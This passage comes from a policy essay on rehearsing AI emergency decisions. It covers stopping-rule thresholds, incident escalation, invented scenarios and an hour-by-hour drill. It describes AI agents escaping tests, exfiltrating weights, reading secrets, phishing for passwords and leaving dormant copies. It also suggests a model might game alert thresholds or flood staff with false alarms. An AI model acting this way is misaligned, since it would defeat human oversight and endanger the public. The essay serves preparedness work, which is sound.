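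Whether the assessors improve crisis capacity will depend largely on whether their scope includes people's decisions. The September escape would be a good place to start. Someone could ask the staff on duty that Sunday what they were doing between the eighteenth minute, when the first person looked at the alert, and two hours later, when they stopped the work.

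## How to design a rehearsal for AI emergency decisions

Interviews could explain why OpenAI's staff took as long as they did to stop the work after the escape of September 2026. To find out whether others would have been faster, the company could give a different team the same evidence in the same order, without telling them how the incident ended. Similarly, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that companies and agencies hold regular tabletop exercises simulating past incidents and near misses, partly so that staff don't forget the near misses.

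Rehearsals based on real events leave the organizer much less to invent, and nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched. But real events only cover what has already gone wrong, so a company also needs exercises with invented scenarios.

### Turning a small crisis into a rehearsal

A company can turn a real event into a rehearsal in five steps:

1. Choose an event that could have ended much worse.
2. Freeze the record of who knew what, and what they thought, before hindsight changes it.
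3. Replay the event with a worse ending.
4. Change one authority or rule, and replay it again.
5. Test the change on staff who were not involved.

To choose an event for the rehearsal, a company can use the 2026 escalation framework that Gomez and colleagues designed to decide which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order, then escalates the incident, issues a lesser alert or discards it. The table applies the criteria to the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated on June 27, 2026. The answers are judgments based on the public record.

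| Criterion | Question | June 27 alert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the event? | Yes |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | No |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did weights leave the company, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, since agents were reaching machines they should not have |
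| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier events? | Yes, a team had seen the message board in late May |
| Harm | Has severe harm occurred? | None known |
| Spread | Does containing it need other countries' help? | No |
| Irreversible harm | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that could affect other systems? | Probably |

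An assessor would have issued at least an alert and might have escalated. The pattern criterion is particularly useful here because it would have made somebody look for the May sighting.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. Events that end in an alert are probably the best material for a rehearsal, since they reveal something serious but leave people free to study it. One of the two alerts concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens, but the known harm was limited.

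Discarded incidents may still be worth rehearsing. In one, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI had not caused the attack, which is reasonable for a framework about AI harm. But it would be among the most valuable of the ten for a rehearsal, because so much depended on whether a warning reached someone who would act on it. A company choosing incidents to rehearse should therefore not require that AI caused the harm when the event involved a difficult decision. Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

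To freeze the record, the company should save both the logs and screenshots of what people had in front of them. Logs show what the computers recorded, but an engineer at two in the morning may have seen only one line of a crowded dashboard. Everyone who took part in the decision should also write down, separately and preferably within a day, what they believed and how likely they thought a real emergency was.

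Such a record reveals the company's weaknesses, so it should be hard to steal and kept where the models can't access it. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets in July 2026, and an agent that found the script for an upcoming exercise would have the company's plan for catching it.

The organizer of a replay changes the piece of luck that made the event harmless and keeps everything before it the same. In a replay of the September escape, the agent might send the outside chatbot a password along with its questions, and nobody would discover this for another hour. The evidence for the first 18 minutes stays the same, so the team faces the same choice the staff on duty faced. Some teams, chosen by lot, should get a harmless ending. Otherwise, everyone will soon learn that the right answer in a replay is to stop.

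The organizer can also vary the evidence. Gomez and colleagues changed details of each incident, such as how many countries it affected, to find when their classification would change. A company could test its staff the same way. If a team lets the run continue after one forbidden connection but stops it after five, the company has learned what its staff treat as serious, which may differ from the written policy.

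Next, one team might replay the event under the present rules while another replays it under a rule that treats any contact with an outside address as a severe alert. Everything else should stay the same, because a company that changes the rule, the phone list and the shift leader together won't know which change helped. The last test should use a different event and staff who joined after the September case, because people who know that case will be looking for a chatbot.

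### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Responders who have to work out from scratch how much evidence justifies a pause will probably wait too long. The company can settle this beforehand with a simple rule, which is to pause when

probability of the loss × size of the loss > cost of pausing

The threshold probability for pausing is the cost of the pause divided by the possible loss. If a day's pause costs $5 million and the possible loss is $2 billion, the threshold is 0.25 percent. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that an alert is false should still pause, because the remaining 1 percent is four times the threshold.

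The threshold depends heavily on the action. All of these figures are invented, and they assume that the action would prevent the whole loss.

| Action | Cost | Threshold for a $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for an hour | About $208,000 | 0.01% |
| Pause for a day | $5 million | 0.25% |
| Pause for two weeks | $70 million | 3.5% |
| Withdraw a public model that hospitals rely on | $300 million | 15% |

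A short pause needs almost no evidence, so an unsure responder can usually start with one and use the time to find out more. A withdrawal that would hurt hospitals needs much better evidence, and more senior people should be responsible for it.

The rule leaves out several things, including whether the action would work. If a model has already copied itself elsewhere, pausing the original might prevent only a tenth of the loss. The threshold for a day's pause then rises tenfold, to 2.5 percent, and the company should focus on finding the copy.

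The threshold for pausing also depends on whose losses the company counts. If $1.9 billion of the $2 billion loss would fall on other people, a company that counted only its own $100 million would not pause until the probability of the loss reached 5 percent, which is 20 times too high. Someone outside the company should therefore see the loss figure it uses.

The probability will always be a guess, and responders may disagree about it. Suppose half the team puts it at 0.1 percent and the other half at 5 percent. The average is about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times the threshold, so the team should pause without settling the argument. Under this rule, disagreement is usually not a reason to delay acting, though people often treat it as one.

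Some losses, such as a pandemic that kills millions, can't sensibly be assigned a value. For these, a list of events that always trigger action is better than a calculation. The framework's immediate escalation criterion is such a list, which Gomez and colleagues modeled on international health rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox at once. An AI company could similarly pause whenever model weights appear to have left its servers, regardless of the estimated odds.

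A capable model might also respond to the rule by staying just below the threshold, or by setting off false alarms until staff stop believing them. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which stop a system automatically and are easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Deliberate undermining calls for a planned series of stronger measures, each properly authorized. People must also remove the threat before they relax containment, because a model might leave dormant copies and start again.

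The distinction is useful, but on-call staff will rarely know which case they are facing. Starting with the circuit-breaker seems right for a single training run, because it causes little disruption and works reasonably well in both cases. Doing the same for a national network would be reckless. Gruetzemacher warns that the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power, could cause catastrophic damage.

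### Building an exercise from nothing

To avoid rehearsing only familiar worries, Mengesha and colleagues choose three features of a scenario in advance, give each two possible values, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks involving AI, the features are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the important step. For loss of control, the features are how widely the capability is available, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

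The table fills in the cyber version with invented scenarios for an AI company.

| | Intended? | Who has the capability | Who acts | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Few | AI alone | A spy at one company sets an unreleased model loose on a rival's network |
| B | Yes | Few | Human approves | An employee uses an unreleased model to look for flaws in power-grid software |
| C | Yes | Many | AI alone | Criminals run thousands of copies of a freely available model that attack hospitals |
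| D | Yes | Many | Human approves | Criminals get attack plans from a public chatbot and carry them out themselves |
| E | No | Few | AI alone | An agent under test breaks out and copies itself |
| F | No | Few | Human approves | An engineer approves a model's repair, which cuts the company off from its own data centers |
| G | No | Many | AI alone | Coding agents at hundreds of firms delete backups they have mistaken for unused files |
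| H | No | Many | Human approves | Programmers everywhere accept the same insecure code from one assistant |

A company that holds an exercise every quarter could use A, D, F and G in one year and B, C, E and H in the next. Each set covers every pairing of two features, such as an unintended event at many firms, so even one year's exercises are varied. Mengesha and colleagues found that scenarios within one class of threat differed about as much as the classes did, which suggests that varying these features matters more than covering every type of threat. Their method depends on which three features the organizer picks. The organizer can draw lots for practical details that aren't in the table, such as the hour, the weather and who is on holiday.

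Each inject should change, or at least seem to change, what a sensible person would do. It should also arrive as it would in a real emergency. An alert should appear in the alerting system and a journalist's question in the press office's inbox, because if a facilitator hands over the news in an envelope, everyone will know it is important. Some injects should be false leads.

Mengesha and colleagues rate government capabilities with three questions that also help to place injects. The questions, applied at each point in the scenario, are whether the action is needed yet, whether a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and whether the action could still reach its target. The first moment when all three answers are yes is the earliest anyone could fairly be expected to act. An organizer who works out this moment for each decision beforehand can measure delay from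 it, and won't blame participants for missing something they couldn't have known.

In at least one scenario, stopping the model should be the wrong choice. In a variant of C, hospitals under attack are using the company's own public model to find and repair the break-ins when an alert suggests that the model may be misbehaving. The evidence is weak, and the probability of misbehavior is perhaps 2 percent, well below the 15 percent threshold. Withdrawing the model would leave the hospitals undefended, so the team should keep it running and watch it closely. Without such a scenario, a company could train its staff to stop everything and wrongly consider them ready.

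The people who would make the decisions in a real emergency should take part, using the same phones they would use then. A deputy who stands in for the chief executive learns something, but the rehearsal then doesn't test whether the chief executive answers a call in the middle of the night.

If a rehearsal uses real phone lines, somebody may mistake it for an emergency. During NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise in November 1983, staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders were already afraid of a surprise attack, and their forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. An exercise that seems routine in a calm year could alarm observers in a tense one, and the same would be true of a rehearsal in which an AI company suddenly locked its servers and called the government.

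People can also mistake an emergency for an exercise. When air traffic controllers phoned the US military about a hijacked aircraft on September 11, 2001, the person who answered asked whether it was real or an exercise. The military was running a large drill that week.

A surprise alert can't be labeled as a drill, so a small control team should know the plan, listen to the calls, and intercept any that are about to reach someone outside the exercise. Calls to a government should begin with an agreed phrase that identifies the drill. A different phrase should mean that something real has happened and the exercise is over. The engineer should actually stop a run, so the organizer should choose an inexpensive one.

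### One Saturday, hour by hour

This example works through scenario E for a company in California and the US government together. Everything in it is invented except the reporting laws. The government has named a lead agency for AI emergencies, a step Mengesha and colleagues recommend because it costs little and can be taken before a crisis.

| Time | What participants learn | Company | Government |
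|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | An agent under test has sent data to an unknown address. It may be a badly configured test | The engineer puts the chance of an escape at 1 percent and pauses the run at 02:20 | Not yet involved |
| 03:00 | Up to a tenth of the model's weights may have left | The head of security does not answer. A deputy locks away the weights | Not yet involved |
| 04:00 | Nobody can tell whether an earlier transfer sent the rest | The deputy now thinks 20 percent and calls the government | The duty officer decides whether to wake the lead agency |
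| 06:00 | A cloud provider finds an unknown model on an account opened with a stolen card | Tells the provider how to recognize its model | Asks the provider to suspend the account, and checks whether it could order this |
| 08:00 | The account is gone, but someone proposes closing the whole data center | Gives its estimate of the remaining risk | Weighs the proposal and leaves the center open |
| 09:00 | A second copy may be running in China | Prepares a description that is safe to share | Looks for the right person to contact in Beijing |
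| 11:00 | A bank's website has failed, and a journalist blames the model | Replies that it does not know | Calls the bank, which has let a security certificate expire |
| 13:00 | The first copy had emailed thousands of people, asking for passwords | Supplies examples of the emails | Warns the public at 13:45 |
| 02:00 Sunday | Twenty-four hours have passed | Has sent its written report and keeps the run paused | Decides who must approve a restart |

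The engineer's decision at 02:20 is the easiest in the table if the stopping rule exists. Without the rule, it may be the hardest, because the engineer would have to justify stopping an expensive run on evidence that is 99 percent likely to mean nothing. Yet even a 1 percent chance of a real problem makes the expected loss from continuing $20 million, compared with $5 million for a day's pause.

By 04:00 the company may have no legal duty to call anyone. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls would count without confirmed harm, but the deputy doesn't yet know whether this model did so. The deadlines that Zhang and colleagues list are also too long to help. California requires a report within 24 hours when there is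 an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, and the European Union's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that waited until the law required a call could end up calling after the public warning, so its own plan should set a much earlier deadline.

At 08:00 the officials face a case in which stopping is wrong. They put the chance that the data center holds another copy at 10 percent, so the expected loss from leaving it open is $200 million. Closing it would cut off two hospital groups and an ambulance service, at an estimated cost of $400 million. On these figures, leaving it open is better, but only just. If the provider reported a second suspicious account, the chance might pass 20 percent, and closing would become the better choice. Officials should write that down at the time, so that whoever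 takes over at noon knows what would justify reconsidering the decision.

The bank inject tests whether people will wait for evidence. After nine hours of bad news, participants would find it natural to blame the model for a failed website. A public warning that wrongly mentioned the bank could start a rush to withdraw money.

The warning should tell people what to do, in this case to ignore the emails and change any password they have given away. It should admit that officials do not know whether other copies exist, and give a time for the next announcement. The company and the government can write most of this months earlier, with blanks for the details. They should publish within minutes of each other, because the public will notice any difference between their accounts.

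The government's delay in acting against the rented account is fairly measured from 06:00, because nobody knew about the account before then. If the provider suspended it at 07:30, the delay was 90 minutes. The next question is how much of that time officials spent finding out whether they had the power to order the suspension.

The organizer should repeat the morning with another team but give it a harmless ending, in which the transfer turns out to be a misdirected backup. If the run restarts at 10:00, the pause has cost about $1.6 million. Managers should tell the engineer, in front of colleagues, that the decision to pause was right.

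### Calling Beijing at nine in the morning

Until recently, the official who has to reach China in this exercise would have had little guidance. During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same agreement and plans for talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

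In mid-November the US and China were still developing the channel. They also planned to exchange good practice on evaluating and testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if something serious happened with one of its own models. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

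Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval by the American and Chinese leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize the next steps. In the exercise, an American official might immediately reach an officer in Beijing who has no power to suspend a cloud account and doesn't know who does.

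Both governments could learn a good deal from working through a single invented case, such as the suspected copy in a Chinese data center. Each might work out who would answer, what that person could order, and how much technical detail the other side would share. They would not need to reveal anything about real models. Before that, they could test the line. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knows that it works and what a routine message looks like. Regular tests would also make officials in Beijing less likely to mistake an American drill for an attack or a cover story.

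### Exchanging planned responses

The company, the cloud provider and the government in the example could have found some of their problems by reading one another's plans, without an exercise. Existing safety policies mostly cover what a company will do to prevent an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies routinely exchange if-then plans for what they will do when prevention fails, including the reasoning they will use to decide how to respond to a warning.

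A public authority would keep these plans in a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and each organization would state what would trigger a response, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. Suppose the company's plan relies on a cloud provider suspending an account after a phone call, while the provider's plan requires a court order. Anyone who read the two plans together would notice the conflict within minutes, but the exercise loses 90 minutes to it, and the loss could be much greater in a real emergency.

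In experiments on climate cooperation, people contributed much less to avoiding a catastrophic threshold when they did not know where it lay, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI companies face a similar problem, because each has less reason to prepare if it cannot tell what the others will do. Published plans would reduce that uncertainty even if nobody agreed on how likely an emergency was.

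Companies have reasons to resist making specific plans, since vague ones leave executives free to choose later and preserve their bargaining power with regulators. Some might also file impressive plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. The bond would discourage empty promises, but it might encourage companies to set triggers so high that they never have to act.

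Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could also create false confidence if people treated a filed plan as proof of readiness. The best protection is to test the plans. Mengesha includes regular tabletop exercises among the registry's few essential parts, along with a set of scenarios, organizations willing to file, and a body to review what they submit. Calling the number in each plan without warning would be even cheaper and would catch many of the worst failures.

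A collection of emergency plans would interest thieves and hostile governments. Mengesha would let many people see the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. Mengesha and colleagues, and Gomez and colleagues, each decided that publishing their research on weaknesses was worth the risk, partly because they had used public sources. This reasoning does not apply to a company's exercise results, which might reveal that nobody watches a particular server on Sundays. The company should fix such a fault before telling anyone outside, and then share the general lesson.

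Antitrust law also complicates joint exercises. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, so two AI companies that promised each other in an exercise to stop training after a certain alert might have to defend that promise in court. They have more freedom to share warnings. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have already agreed to exchange information on risks and safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A government agency should preferably run the joint exercise, each company should decide separately, and nobody should discuss prices or release dates. Companies could still compare how long a warning took to reach their leaders, which is probably the most useful thing they could learn from one another.

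### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what an AI company needs to know.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time until the person with authority knows | From the first recorded signal to the moment when someone who can order a stop confirms that they understand it |
| Time to the first reversible action | From the same signal to a step that limits the danger and can be undone, such as a pause |
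| False alarms | Share of harmless scenarios in which the team stops the work, alongside the share of dangerous ones in which it fails to |
| Performance without a key person | The other measures again, with someone important unexpectedly out of reach |

Organizers should time the response from the first signal rather than from when somebody reads it, because otherwise three hours with an alert unread won't count as a delay. They should consider the person with authority informed only once that person can explain the problem back in a sentence, since an email to the chief executive may sit unopened.

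The best balance between false alarms and missed emergencies depends on how often alerts are real. Suppose one team stops the work in 90 percent of dangerous scenarios and 80 percent of harmless ones. Another team is calmer and stops it in 80 percent of dangerous scenarios and 20 percent of harmless ones. With the earlier figures of $5 million for a pause and $2 billion for a loss, the average cost of an alert would be:

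| Team | If 1 alert in 1,000 is real | If 1 alert in 50 is real |
|---|---|---|
| The nervous team | $4.2 million | $8.0 million |
| The calm team | $1.4 million | $9.1 million |
| A team that always pauses | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

The calm team does by far the best when real emergencies are very rare, but the worst when they are more common. When one alert in 50 is real, pausing every time beats both teams, because even a few missed emergencies cost more than all the false alarms. A company therefore can't judge a false-alarm rate without some idea of how often its severe alerts are real. Pausing every time also has a drawback that the table leaves out. With one severe alert a week, the company would spend $260 million a year on pauses, and managers would soon look for reasons to rate alerts as less severe.

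Absences should be random and should sometimes include the person everyone relies on. If a team takes 12 minutes to pause a run when the head of security is available and 55 minutes otherwise, its good average depends on that person being reachable.

Independent judges should also rate how sensible each decision was. To guard against outcome bias, they should see only what the team knew at the time.

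### Testing whether rehearsal works

A company that holds exercises and then improves cannot be sure that the exercises helped. Its alerts may have become clearer, or its nervous staff may have left. A randomized trial would largely remove this doubt.

The company would randomly assign half its on-call teams to rehearsals. The others would spend the same amount of time reading and discussing the written plan, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference in test results. All the teams would take unannounced tests after six and twelve months, with scenarios they had not practiced. Whoever is on call should take the tests, including people who joined last week.

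The number of teams depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

15.7 / d²

teams, where d is the effect size, as in the research on reviews. An effect of 0.8 needs about 25 teams in each group. An effect of 0.4 needs about 100, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

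If rehearsals started with the effect that Keiser and Arthur found for reviews (0.79) and that effect shrank by 11 percent each quarter, it would be about 0.63 after six months and 0.50 after twelve. The company would then need about 40 teams per group for the six-month test and 64 for the twelve-month test. Planning for 100 per group would be safer, since applying a skill in an unfamiliar emergency is harder than repeating it.

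A surprise test before the trial would reduce the number of teams needed, because the company could adjust for how fast each team already was. If the earlier and later results had a correlation of 0.6, the company would need about a third fewer teams (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). But the first test is itself a rehearsal, so it would also give the comparison group some practice. The six-month test could have the same effect, so half the teams in each group should skip it to check whether it improved the results at twelve months.

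Even 25 teams per group may be too many for one company. With four people in each team, the trial would need 200 people, or 800 with 100 teams per group. A company could count every combination of staff on the rota as a separate team, but then the same engineer might be in both groups and tell colleagues what to expect.

Comparing whole companies would be far harder. Very few can afford to train the most advanced models, and Zhang and colleagues count only twelve that had published safety policies for such models by December 2025. If six of them held rehearsals and six did not, the comparison would be likely to detect only an effect of at least 1.6, about twice as large as the one for reviews. The twelve also hire one another's staff and copy one another's policies, which would blur any difference between the groups. None of them would be likely to let a researcher stop it from rehearsing.

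The practical approach is to combine teams from several companies and randomly assign them within each company, so that every company has teams in both groups. An outside organization could run the trial and publish only the combined results, which would keep each company's weaknesses private and limit what competitors learned about one another. With five companies, the trial would need ten teams from each to detect a large effect and 40 from each to detect a moderate one.
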